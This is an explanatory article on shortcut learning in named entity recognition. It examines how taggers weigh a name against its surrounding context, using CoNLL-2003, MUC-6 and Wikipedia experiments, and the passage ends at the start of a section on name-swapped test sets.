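# Shortcut learning in NLP models: when names, titles and nearby words stand in for each other

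## Names, contexts and shortcuts

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a type, such as person, location or organisation. Programs now do this well on news text, but a good score doesn't show how a program arrives at its labels. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives three ways to work out that "Nicholas Romanov" is a person in the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". Nicholas is a fairly common first name. The capitalised word after it ends in "-ov", which suggests a Slavic surname. And only a person can abdicate a throne, so any name in that position must be a person's.

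In "Nicholas Romanov abdicated", the first name, the surname's ending and the verb all suggest that the name refers to a person. If the name came from an unfamiliar language, the first name and ending would not help, but the verb would still show that it refers to a person. In "The Nicholas Romanov left port at dawn", the name suggests the wrong label, because the sentence is about a ship. A program that relies on only one of these clues can give the same answer for the first sentence as a program that uses all three.

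### How NER works and how researchers score it

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a named entity as roughly anything that a proper name can refer to, but each dataset has its own short list of types. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder built CoNLL-2003, the dataset that comes up most often in this field, for a competition between NER programs (*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, 2003). It has four types: person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG) and a catch-all (MISC) that includes adjectives like "Italian" and events like the "1000 Lakes Rally". The boundaries between types are partly a matter of convention. For example, the definitions in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), which condense the CoNLL guidelines, put named animals and fictional characters under PER and religions under MISC.

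A program receives a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words and punctuation marks or, in newer models, pieces of words. It gives each token a tag. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", the correct tags are ORG for "U.N.", PER for "Ekeus", LOC for "Baghdad", and O (for "outside") for everything else.

Developers train the program on a training set of sentences that people have tagged by hand. They then test it on a separate set of hand-tagged sentences, the test set. The English half of CoNLL-2003 has 946 Reuters articles from late August 1996 for training and 231 from December 1996 for testing.

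The usual score combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the program's names that are right, and recall is the share of the names in the text that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which sits closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. For example:

Suppose a text contains 10 names, and a program marks 8 items as names, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

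Papers often multiply F1 by 100, and they also count differently. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give credit for a name only if the program finds both its exact extent and its type, whereas Agarwal and colleagues score each token separately. *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), a small benchmark of ambiguous names, averages the F1 scores for each type, so a zero on one type lowers the overall score. Comparisons of F1 scores from different papers are therefore unreliable unless the papers count the same way.

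The CoNLL organisers also scored a program that ignored context. It listed the names that had only one type in the training set and marked them wherever they appeared in the test set. Its precision was 71.91% and its recall 50.90%, for an F1 of 59.61. The best of the sixteen competing systems reached 88.76, so the list of names alone achieved about two thirds of the winning score. This is a reason to be cautious about what a respectable F1 proves.

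Experiments on this subject mostly use three kinds of model. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens; researchers often pair two of them, one for each direction. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns to fill in blanked-out words across a large body of text, so its representation of each word depends on the words on both sides. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a particular task. A large language model, as the term is now usually used, is a far bigger network, such as GPT-3, that continues a text and can perform a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

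### Internal and external evidence

NER researchers still use McDonald's 1993 distinction between internal and external evidence. Internal evidence comes from the name itself, such as a familiar first name, a typical ending, capital letters or a "Ltd" at the end. External evidence comes from the context, meaning the rest of the sentence. Two of the three ways to recognise "Nicholas Romanov" are internal. Agarwal and colleagues treat the "-ov" ending as a more general case of knowing the name, since it lets a program recognise a surname that was not in its training data.

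Internal evidence has a limit, which Jurafsky and Martin illustrate with four sentences containing the name "Washington". The name refers to a person born into slavery, a team leading a four-game series, the place where Blair arrives, and a political body that passes a seatbelt law. A program that looks only at the name must give all four uses the same tag, so it will get at least three wrong.

Some contexts, by contrast, show an entity's type without help from the name. In "The flight to X leaves in two hours", X must be a location, whatever the name. Agarwal and colleagues call these constraining contexts, and their examples include "My name is X" for persons and "The CEO of X resigned" for organisations. A program that mislabels an unfamiliar name in such a context has failed to use the information the context provides.

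Names are legitimate evidence of an entity's type, because many contexts leave the type open. Agarwal and colleagues mention "X said" as a pattern that points to a person with high precision, but Jurafsky and Martin's sample passage has both "United Airlines said" and a spokesman, Tim Wagner, who "said". Only the names and Wagner's job title distinguish the company from the man. A competent reader of English relies on the name or the context, whichever is more informative, and usually follows the context when the two conflict.

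Things go wrong when a program lets one source do the work of the other, and this can happen in two directions.

A model can rely on the context around a name instead of the name itself. Suppose a program tags whatever follows "Mr." as a person. This rule works very well on most news stories but fails on Mr. Coffee, a brand of coffee machine. The rule is also more useful on some datasets than on others. By Agarwal and colleagues' count, an honorific (a title such as "Mr.") precedes about 35% of the person names in the test set of MUC-6, an older news benchmark, but under 3% of those in the CoNLL-2003 test set.

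A program can also use the name as a substitute for the context. For example, it might tag "Washington" as a location everywhere because the word usually is one. The CoNLL organisers' list makes the same substitution. This error is easier to overlook because knowing names is a legitimate part of the job and the program is using the words it is supposed to label.

### What a shortcut is

The general vocabulary for this comes from computer vision. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that a model learns.

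The rules a model could learn fall into nested groups. Only some give the right answers on the training data. Only some of those also work on new data of the same kind, because the rest have merely fitted accidents of the training examples. Of the rules that work on both, the few that keep working when the data change in a systematic way are the intended solutions, and those that fail are shortcuts.

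"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features were enough to separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended feature, and the network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

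Real photographs produce the same effect. A network that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach, and a network can describe a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep". In both cases, context stands in for the object. Another example from Geirhos and colleagues fits names better: a standard network labels a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant". Texture belongs to the animal and is useful evidence of what the animal is, but the network goes wrong by relying on it alone. A tagger that relies only on the usual meaning of "Washington" makes much the same error.

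Several factors partly explain why models learn such rules. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data of the same kind seldom helps, because it contains the same convenient pattern.

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey that was also published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, applies the idea to language. It divides the features a model learns into useless, robust and non-robust ones. Non-robust features help on data like the training data but fail elsewhere, and a model that relies heavily on them has learned a shortcut. The survey's examples include single words that happen to occur with a label, words shared by two parts of the input, the position of the answer in a passage,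 and writing style. It attributes the problem to skewed datasets, the model's size and pre-training, and fine-tuning, during which models tend to learn the easy features first.

Most of the survey concerns models with fewer than a billion parameters, and it calls BERT a large language model, which few people would do now. Its section on prompted models covers GPT-3, in which researchers had found a "common token bias", a preference for answers that were frequent in its pretraining text. This is similar to classifying a name by what it usually denotes. GPT-3 also lost less accuracy than BERT on most of the harder tests, but it still did much better when a known shortcut gave the right answer than when the shortcut gave the wrong one. By 2024 there was enough work on prompted models for a review of shortcuts in that setting alone, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues,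 2024).

Du and colleagues accept that low-level pattern recognition may be useful for tasks like NER, and are concerned instead about tasks that need deeper understanding. The example of the four Washingtons suggests that they concede slightly too much. Pattern recognition will tag most names correctly, but the names it gets wrong are those that can only be classified by understanding the sentence.

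Writers on shortcuts often discuss spurious correlations, links between a cue and a label that hold in the data but that the task gives no reason to rely on. They disagree about which correlations count as spurious. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task, while *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) contrasts superficial correlations with causal signals.

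### Why an ordinary test set misses shortcuts

Most benchmarks come from a single pool of text, which their makers divide into a training part and a test part. In the ideal case, the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Du and colleagues write this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), meaning that inputs X and labels Y occur together with the same probabilities in both parts. Any cue that helps in training therefore helps just as much in the test. CoNLL-2003 only approximates this case because four months separate its two parts, but both come from the same news agency and are written in the same style.

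Two programs can work very differently and still have almost the same accuracy. Suppose one tags names by their usual type, another uses the surrounding sentence, and they give different tags to 2 names in every 100. Their accuracies on the whole set of names can then differ by at most two percentage points. In general, if two rules disagree on a share *d* of the examples, their accuracies can differ by at most *d*. A test set can distinguish the rules only if it contains enough examples on which they disagree, and a test set from the same pool as the training set contains about as small a share of those examples.

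Shortcuts can fail when the data change, which researchers call a distribution shift. Du and colleagues report that the accuracy of BERT's smaller version drops by more than 20% on language-understanding tasks when the test data come from a different distribution. Such a drop is evidence that part of the learned rule did not carry over, but researchers have to alter the input to identify the cue.

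### Three kinds of test

One approach is to hide part of the input and see how well a model does with the rest, for example with only "___ abdicated the throne in 1917" or only "Nicholas Romanov". Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines, and cite a model that answered questions about a film without seeing it. A high score shows that the visible part is enough to get the answer, but not that a model given the whole sentence uses that part.

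Another way to test for a shortcut is to replace part of the input and keep the rest, for instance by putting a rarer name before "abdicated" or by rewriting the words around "Nicholas Romanov". If the correct label stays the same but the model's answer changes, the model was relying on what the researchers took out. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

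The remaining kind of test uses examples in which the cues conflict, such as the elephant-skinned cat. "Florence abdicated the throne in 1917" could test this with names, because "Florence" usually means a city but the sentence requires a person. The model's answer shows which cue it follows. Geirhos and colleagues ask that any test on shifted data have a well-defined intended solution. For names, that means the context must make clear to a human reader what the name refers to.

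## Taggers that see only the word or only its context

In a partial-input test, a model gets only part of the input. Agarwal and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind for names in *Computational Linguistics* in 2021. They built some taggers that receive only the word and others that receive only its context, then compared these with ordinary taggers that receive both. The models are old now, but the method of separating the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend on them.

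They used three collections of text. CoNLL-2003 and MUC-6 each have their own training and test sets. The third, from Wikipedia, served only as a test set for taggers trained on CoNLL's news stories, so it gives some idea of how well each tagger handles a distribution shift.

### How each tagger works

The simplest tagger is a lookup table, similar to the CoNLL organisers' list of names. It gives each word the tag that the word had most often in the training set. A word that is missing from the table, or whose most common tags tie, gets O.

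Another word-only tagger replaces the table with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers (here 300) that reflects which other words a word tends to occur with. The vectors come from GloVe, a public collection computed from a large web crawl. For each tag, a logistic regression multiplies the 300 numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. It then turns the totals into probabilities.

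Word vectors help with names missing from the training set. Agarwal and colleagues cite older work in which the words nearest to "france" were "austria", "belgium", "germany" and "italy". So a tagger that has learned that "France" is a location will probably tag "Belgium" correctly even if the training set never mentions it. But the tagger still can't distinguish Jurafsky and Martin's four uses of "Washington".

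The context-only taggers use LSTMs. In the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", one LSTM processes the words from left to right and another from right to left. Each updates its hidden state, a list of numbers summarizing the words so far, after every word. An ordinary tagger labels "Ekeus" using hidden states that already include "Ekeus". The context-only tagger instead uses the left-to-right state after "official" and the right-to-left state after "heads", joined end to end. Agarwal and colleagues also built versions that use only the preceding words or only the following words.

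All the LSTM taggers end in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses the tags for a whole sentence together. It adds up the scores for each tag and each pair of neighbouring tags, then picks the sequence with the highest total. For example, if the scores for the individual words in "Bank of England" favour ORG, ORG, LOC, the CRF can change the last tag to ORG.

BERT is harder to divide because it mixes information from all the words at every layer. Agarwal and colleagues tried and failed to split its representations into a word part and a context part, so they used a cruder method. For the word-only version, they fine-tuned BERT on single words. For the context-only version, they used the ordinary fine-tuned BERT and replaced one word at a time at test time with a reserved vocabulary entry that has no meaning.

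"Context" in these experiments means everything except the target word, so the other words of a name remain visible. When the target is "Romanov", for example, the context includes "Nicholas". The context-only taggers therefore use some of what McDonald would call internal evidence, and their scores on names of several words are probably somewhat inflated.

### The scores

The table gives token-level F1 scores, multiplied by 100. A token is right only if its type is right.

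| Tagger | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Logistic regression on the word's vector | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| LSTM, preceding context only | 50.8 | 28.4 | 64.7 |
| LSTM, following context only | 56.6 | 29.6 | 59.2 |
| LSTM, context on both sides | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
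| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

On every dataset, the word alone gives a better score than the context alone. Even the lookup table beats all the context-only LSTMs, though by only half a point on MUC-6. Context-only BERT beats the lookup table on Wikipedia and MUC-6, although Agarwal and colleagues say that every context-only system scores below the table.

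The lookup table owes its score to names that occur in both the training and the test set. These make up 64.60% of the name tokens in CoNLL's test set and 64.08% in MUC-6's, but only 41.55% of the Wikipedia name tokens occur in CoNLL's training set. Since the table marks every unknown word as O, its recall cannot exceed these shares. Its actual recall is lower, at 56.6% on CoNLL, 54.4% on MUC-6 and 28.5% on Wikipedia, because it misses names whose words usually have a different tag or none, such as a surname that is also a common place name.

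Logistic regression reaches a recall of 74.3% on CoNLL, 71.7% on MUC-6 and 48.9% on Wikipedia. All three figures are higher than the overlap, so it must be tagging some names that aren't in the training set. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition* (2021) later reported something similar for GPT-2, an early example of a model that continues a text. GPT-2 could classify names quite well without a sentence around them, and earlier exposure to the words inside a name mattered much more than exposure to the exact name.

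BERT scores 28.7 points lower on CoNLL with only the context than with only the word, but just 3.0 points lower on MUC-6. Name overlap between the training and test sets does not explain this difference. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the large gap on CoNLL to such overlap, but by their own count, MUC-6 has nearly as much. The contexts in MUC-6 may be more informative.

Small gaps in the table also deserve some caution, because details of training can evidently matter as much as the information a tagger receives. Agarwal and colleagues trained another tagger that passes fixed GloVe vectors straight to a CRF. It has the word's vector, as the logistic regression does, plus some information from neighbouring tags, but it scores only 65.6 on CoNLL, against 77.2 for the regression. When they let training adjust the vectors, the score rose to 79.0.

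### Finding names and typing them

The scores above combine two decisions: whether a word belongs to a name at all, and which type the name has. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues score the first one separately: a token counts as found if the tagger gives it any entity type, even the wrong one. Dividing the ordinary recall by the recall on this easier task gives the share of the found tokens that also received the right type. The article doesn't make this calculation, but its figures allow it:

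| Share of name tokens (%) | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only BERT: found | 95.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Of those, given the right type | 84 | 66 | 84 |
| Context-only BERT: found | 74.7 | 91.5 | 73.5 |
| Of those, given the right type | 86 | 83 | 97 |

When BERT recognises that a hidden word belongs to a name, it usually gets the type right, and at least as often as when it has only the word. The same is true of the older models. Logistic regression gives the right type to 86% of the name tokens it finds on CoNLL, 65% on Wikipedia and 86% on MUC-6, while the LSTM with context on both sides gets 90%, 79% and 92% right.

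These percentages are hard to compare because each tagger finds a different set of names. A context-only tagger may find mainly the names in sentences with strong clues, which would also be the easiest to classify. This can't fully explain the Wikipedia results, where context-only BERT finds more of the names than word-only BERT and still classifies them better. The other words of a name, which remain visible, may help it there.

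Context-only BERT is bad at leaving ordinary words alone. About half of the words it marks as names on CoNLL and Wikipedia are not names. This makes sense, because hiding an English word also hides its capital letter, which is the most obvious sign of a name. In "The longest wait to load on the West ___ was 13 days", a reader can guess the missing word, "Coast", but can't tell from the rest whether the annotators counted it as part of a name. (They didn't.)

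The main result is therefore limited to detecting names, for which the word is much better evidence than its context. For the choice between person, place and organisation, which is where the four Washingtons cause trouble, the word's advantage disappears in these figures and may even reverse.

### Honorifics and sports scores

Context is more informative in some datasets than in others. Agarwal and colleagues looked for honorifics before names, as in "Mr. X", and for lines of sports results, such as "France 0 Italy 1". CoNLL's annotators tag the countries in such lines as organisations because the names stand for teams.

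| Share of entities in the pattern (%) | Persons after an honorific | Organisations in sports scores |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, training set | 2.74 | 25.89 |
| CoNLL, test set | 2.59 | 32.37 |
| Wikipedia | 4.65 | 0.00 |
| MUC-6, training set | 27.46 | 0.00 |
| MUC-6, test set | 35.08 | 0.00 |

(The article's running text gives the Wikipedia figure for honorifics as a second figure for MUC-6. Its table has the right label.)

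The scores of the one-sided LSTMs fit these counts. Honorifics come before a name, and on MUC-6 the preceding context does better than the following context, by 64.7 to 59.2. On CoNLL, where honorifics are rare and sports scores are common, the following context does better, by 56.6 to 50.8. When a team name opens a line of results, a tagger limited to preceding words has no evidence, while one limited to following words sees a number and another team. On Wikipedia, which has no such lines and few honorifics, the two sides differ by only 1.2 points.

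How far could a tagger get with honorifics alone? Suppose it uses a single rule, "a name after an honorific is a person", and suppose that the rule is never wrong. Its precision is then 1, and its recall *r* is the share of persons that have an honorific. The formula for F1 becomes 2*r* / (1 + *r*). The following arithmetic is not from the article:

- On MUC-6, 2 × 0.3508 / 1.3508 ≈ 0.52.
- On CoNLL, 2 × 0.0259 / 1.0259 ≈ 0.05.
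- On Wikipedia, 2 × 0.0465 / 1.0465 ≈ 0.09.

These are F1 scores for persons only, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule would give a tagger about half of a perfect score on MUC-6 and almost nothing on the other two. A developer who tested the rule only on MUC-6 could conclude that it was important for recognising people, even though most of its value comes from one newspaper's habit of writing "Mr." before surnames.

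Assuming that the rule is never wrong overstates its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' list of honorifics has about fifty entries, including "General", "Coach" and "Director" as well as "Mr." and "Dr.", so the rule would wrongly mark "Motors" in "General Motors" and "Coffee" in the brand name "Mr. Coffee" as people.

The honorific and sports-score patterns are each common enough to account for the whole difference in recall between the preceding-context and following-context taggers, though the counts don't prove that they do. By the article's tally of BERT's answers, about 590 of the 1,562 name tokens in the MUC-6 test set belong to persons. If 35.08% of those follow an honorific, the pattern covers roughly 13% of all name tokens. The preceding-context tagger's recall on MUC-6 is 9.5 points higher than the following-context tagger's. On CoNLL, the sports-score pattern covers about 10% of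 name tokens, and the following-context tagger's recall is 8.3 points higher.

Sports scores explain much less of the drop in performance when the taggers are tested on Wikipedia instead of CoNLL. The recall of the LSTM with context on both sides falls from 52.1% to 21.4%. The sports-score pattern covers 10% of the names, so its loss could account for at most about a third of that fall. The contexts in an encyclopedia must differ from those in a news agency's reports in many other ways. The lookup table also does worse, because it contains fewer of the names.

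What counts as context also depends on the annotators. Agarwal and colleagues treat "Mr." as a word that comes before the name. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024), which concerns novels, treats "Mr. Weston" as a single entity, because the annotators want to map relations between characters and a title helps to tell them apart. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) scores software that finds personal details, and gives the same credit for "Dr. Maya Chen" as for "Maya Chen". But it treats "President" before the same name as a separate piece of information about the person. Agarwal and colleagues list "President" with "Dr.", so their 35% covers two kinds of word that the 2026 paper treats differently.

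### A model with a gate for each source

Agarwal and colleagues built an LSTM tagger to see how much a tagger uses the word when it also has the context. The model keeps word and context evidence separate until the last step and has an adjustable gate for each.

For the word at position *i*, the tagger starts from two lists of numbers:

- *w* = *W x*ᵢ, the word's GloVe vector *x*ᵢ after multiplication by a table of learned weights *W*, which shortens it;
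- *c* = [*f*ᵢ₋₁ ; *b*ᵢ₊₁], the left-to-right state after the previous word and the right-to-left state after the next word, joined end to end.

From these it calculates two gates:

- word gate: *g*_w = σ(*A* [*w* ; *c*])
- context gate: *g*_c = σ(*B* [*w* ; *c*])

*A* and *B* are further learned weights, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The tagger multiplies each list by its gate, adds the results to get *g*_w *w* + *g*_c *c*, and passes the sum to the layers that choose the tag. Both gates depend on the word and the context together, so the tagger can learn to give a word less weight in sentences where it is uninformative. The gates don't have to add up to 1, so both can be high at once.

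These are the average values on CoNLL:

| Token | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a name, tagged correctly | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Part of a name, tagged wrongly | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Not part of a name, tagged correctly | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Not part of a name, tagged wrongly | 0.900 | 0.613 |

For names, the context gate has the same average whether the tag is right or wrong, while the word gate's average is much lower when the tag is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the word and that taggers rely on it too much.

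The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the second half doesn't follow from the gates. Both kinds of error have a high context gate and a low word gate, so the tagger makes its mistakes when the word contributes relatively little. We would expect this if the word were unfamiliar and the tagger fell back on misleading context. A tagger that relied too much on words should make many of its mistakes with a high word gate, as it would if it confidently tagged a ship called "Nicholas Romanov" as a person. Averages over a whole test set don't show whether such cases occur.

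The size of a gate doesn't directly measure how much influence the word or context has. If the numbers in *c* are small, a gate of 0.9 on them may let through less than a gate of 0.6 on large numbers in *w*. Agarwal and colleagues also examined BERT's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the representation of every other word. They found no clear way to combine these weights into one value for the word and one for its context.

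### What people can infer from the context

A context-only tagger may fail because it misses a clue in the sentence or because the sentence contains none. To distinguish these cases, Agarwal and colleagues gave the same task to people. Three annotators looked at each sentence with one word missing and said whether the word was part of a person, location, organisation or miscellaneous name, or not part of a name. They could choose more than one answer, and the researchers used the answer with the most votes. The researchers also repeated one example in each batch of ten and excluded annotators who answered it inconsistently.

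The annotators worked on 20 examples that the context-only LSTM had got right and 200 that it had got wrong. They agreed with the correct label on 17 of the 20. On the LSTM's 200 errors, the annotators' majority answer was right in 47 cases (23.5%) and wrong in 111 (55.5%). The other 42 (21%) had no majority answer.

People could correct only about a quarter of the tagger's mistakes. In one that they could correct, the missing word was the middle of a name, "A. ___ Cooke", belonging to a company president who was about to retire. They got another wrong, in a sentence about Alessandra Mussolini, "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini". All three annotators thought the missing word was a person, but it was "Italy". Their guess is plausible until the word "dictator", and perhaps even after it.

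The annotators' failures suggest that the context in many of these sentences doesn't determine the entity's type, so a tagger also needs the name. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that better use of context could bring only a fairly small improvement, at least judged by human performance.

The study may underestimate what careful readers can do. One sentence mentioned the bodies of "former interior minister ___ Grelombe and his son". The context leaves little doubt that the missing word, "Christophe", is part of a person's name, yet two of the three annotators chose an organisation. Some of the 200 examples also have an ordinary word missing. In a list of footballers, the missing word was "and", and the annotators guessed a person. Errors on ordinary words are weak evidence of whether people can work out the type of a name from its context.

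Like the taggers, the annotators saw only one sentence at a time. More text can make a large difference on a harder task. *IRC-Bench* (2026) removes the names from first-person reminiscences and tests whether a model can identify the specific person, place or event the speaker means. On 200 test passages, GPT-4o was right 33.5% of the time with the full passage but only 12.9% of the time with a single sentence. Naming the Berkeley fire of 1923 is much harder than labelling it as an event, so the figures don't carry over to entity types. Still, the rest of an article may make an entity's type clear when a single sentence does not.

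With the same words hidden, BERT was right on about 66% of the examples that people had got right and about 49% of those they had got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that BERT's training data contained similar contexts. One of the 20 control examples shows what such a context might look like. It is a row from a football league table, which read "Vigo 15 5 5 5 17 17 20" once its first word, "Celta", was hidden. The LSTM correctly tagged the gap as an organisation, while the annotators thought it wasn't a name. Someone who had read hundreds of these rows would know that they begin with a team. Knowing this pattern in Reuters copy helps on the benchmark, but it has little to do with understanding English sentences.

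The annotators also labelled the same 200 examples seeing only the word. They were right on 132 (66%), and logistic regression was right on 146 (73%). The researchers had picked these examples because the context-only tagger failed on them, so the results don't show that words are nearly three times as informative as contexts. Many of the human errors came from the dataset's conventions. For example, annotators called Philadelphia a location, but in CoNLL it is usually a sports team and therefore an organisation.

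A later experiment tested people and BERT on requests for music recommendations, where song and band names often look like ordinary words. *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* (2023) found that BERT's recall was much higher for names it had seen before than for new ones. Its recall on new names was still quite high, which, according to the study, suggests that BERT also relied on context. People did worse on the new names, which can be hard to spot in requests like "songs bands similar to sales getting it on off and on and porches mood", where "sales" and "porches" are bands and the rest contains three song titles.

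### Choosing between taggers after the fact

If the word and the context help with different names, a tagger that combined them well should beat one that uses only one of them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the possible gain with an oracle, an imaginary chooser that has the correct answers. For each token, it picks the correct answer if any of several taggers gave it. The result is an upper limit for any method that picks one tagger's answer for each token.

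| Outputs available to the oracle | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs with preceding or following context | 75.3 | 49.3 | 85.3 |
| The same two, plus the GloVe tagger with adjusted vectors | 92.2 | 72.4 | 94.9 |
| The same three, plus the full LSTM | 95.1 | 76.8 | 96.1 |
| Word-only and context-only BERT | 92.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| The same two, plus full BERT | 96.5 | 90.1 | 98.5 |
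| Context-only LSTM and context-only BERT | 83.7 | 79.0 | 84.6 |

An LSTM that simply joins the preceding and following contexts scores 61.1 on MUC-6, worse than the preceding context alone (64.7), while the oracle reaches 85.3. The oracle also correctly labels 22 of the 47 examples that people could solve and the joint tagger couldn't. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that joining the two contexts' lists of numbers end to end obscures useful clues.

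On Wikipedia, an oracle that chooses between word-only and context-only BERT scores 86.8, compared with 75.2 for BERT with the whole sentence. So BERT sometimes gives the wrong tag when it sees the word and the right one when the word is hidden. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the attention BERT gives to the word itself outweighs the rest of the sentence. On MUC-6, full BERT scores 96.7 and the oracle 93.7, so some names there must require both the word and its context.

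Oracle scores are easy to overrate. If two taggers are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one is right 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), even if neither has any special strength. The article doesn't compare its oracle with one that chooses between two copies of the same tagger, trained from different random starting points, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the taggers using different evidence and how much from having a second guess.

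### Hiding the word only at test time

The scores for BERT also come from an uneven comparison. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the word-only version on single words, the same task it faced in the test. The context-only version was trained on complete sentences, then tested on sentences in which a meaningless symbol replaced a word. Its low score may be partly due to the unfamiliar symbol.

An experiment on a related task suggests that hiding some words during training could make a model much better at using context. Aina, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?*, studied coreference, the task of working out which earlier expression a word such as "she" refers to. They hid the expression and had a model find its antecedent from the context. A model whose training for the task included no hidden expressions got an F1 of 0.50. Hiding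 15% of the expressions during that training raised the score to 0.74, and the model did just as well on ordinary text.

The gain for names could be smaller or larger. Aina and colleagues used the mask symbol that their model had already seen in pretraining, whereas Agarwal and colleagues chose a symbol that the model had not seen before, so that it would not suggest any type. This avoids one bias but probably makes the input even less familiar. The context-only scores for BERT are therefore best read as a lower limit on what it can get from context. The LSTM scores don't have this problem, because the context-only LSTMs were trained on context alone from the start.

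Agarwal and colleagues propose reducing the influence of the word in a few random training examples, so that a tagger learns to use the rest of the sentence. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) uses a similar method, adding training sentences in which a mask replaces the name if three ordinary words come before or after it. About 35% of the names in CoNLL's training set meet that condition.

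Such training has limits. Agarwal's doctoral thesis, *Practical Named Entity Recognition*, argues that a tagger should get an entity's type right in every context that constrains the type, whatever the name. In other contexts, the tagger depends on names it has seen before. How well it handles new names therefore depends partly on how common constraining contexts are and whether it can recognise them.

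To test whether large language models had memorised which label goes with which name, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* replaced the labels in CoNLL with arbitrary symbols, such as A for LOC. It concluded that the models don't rely on such memories. But the names and sentences stayed intact, so the test doesn't separate the word from its context. A model could pass by knowing that Baghdad is a city and learning from the examples in its prompt that cities are labelled A.

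### The missing test on honorifics

Agarwal and colleagues counted the honorifics but did not remove them. They found that the preceding context helps most in MUC-6, the dataset where honorifics are common. This is good evidence that the cue was available in both the training and test data, and the scores are consistent with the taggers using it. It does not prove that "Mr." caused any particular prediction. MUC-6 may have other helpful words before its names, and it has an easier set of labels, with no miscellaneous type.

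A simple, direct test would be to delete the title before each person in the MUC-6 test set, leave everything else alone, and count how many names the tagger no longer finds. Another would be to put "Mr." before company names, in sentences that clearly describe companies, and count how many the tagger labels as people. If a tagger had learned the rule, the first change should lower its recall for persons and the second should lower its precision.

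Nobody seems to have published that experiment. *RockNER* (2021) replaces up to three words of context with less common ones, but it doesn't single out titles. The closest study, *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), tested nine programs that find people's names in medical records so that hospitals can remove them. It filled 100 templates based on real discharge notes with names from 16 lists, which differed in gender, race, popularity and decade. This produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

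In some templates, a title such as "Mr." or "Mrs." or a word such as "son" or "daughter" implies the patient's gender. Xiao and colleagues put men's and women's names into the same templates, so some names matched the implied gender and others clashed with it. Eight of the nine programs did better on the names that matched. The exception was spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, which also had the lowest recall overall.

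A program that looked only at the name would find "Emily" equally often after "Mr." and after "Mrs.", so the result suggests that most of the programs use these words in some way. The margins of error are fairly wide, so the effect is uncertain. The study also doesn't separate titles from words like "daughter", and a name with the wrong title is a different case from a name with no title. It shows that clues to gender near a name can affect whether a program finds it, but not how many of the people in MUC-6 a tagger would miss without "Mr.".

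## Benchmark names replaced and surrounding words changed

Replacing a name with another of the same type is a gentler test than hiding it, because the sentence stays complete. Researchers have also changed the words around the names. Two researchers retested old taggers on news from 24 years later.

### The same sentences with names from other countries

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, trained taggers on the original CoNLL-2003 data and then changed the names of people in the test set. For each of the 15 most populous countries, they made 20 full names from common first and family names. They replaced every person's name in the test set with one of these, scored the taggers, and repeated this with each of the other 19. Where the original had only a surname, they inserted only the new surname.

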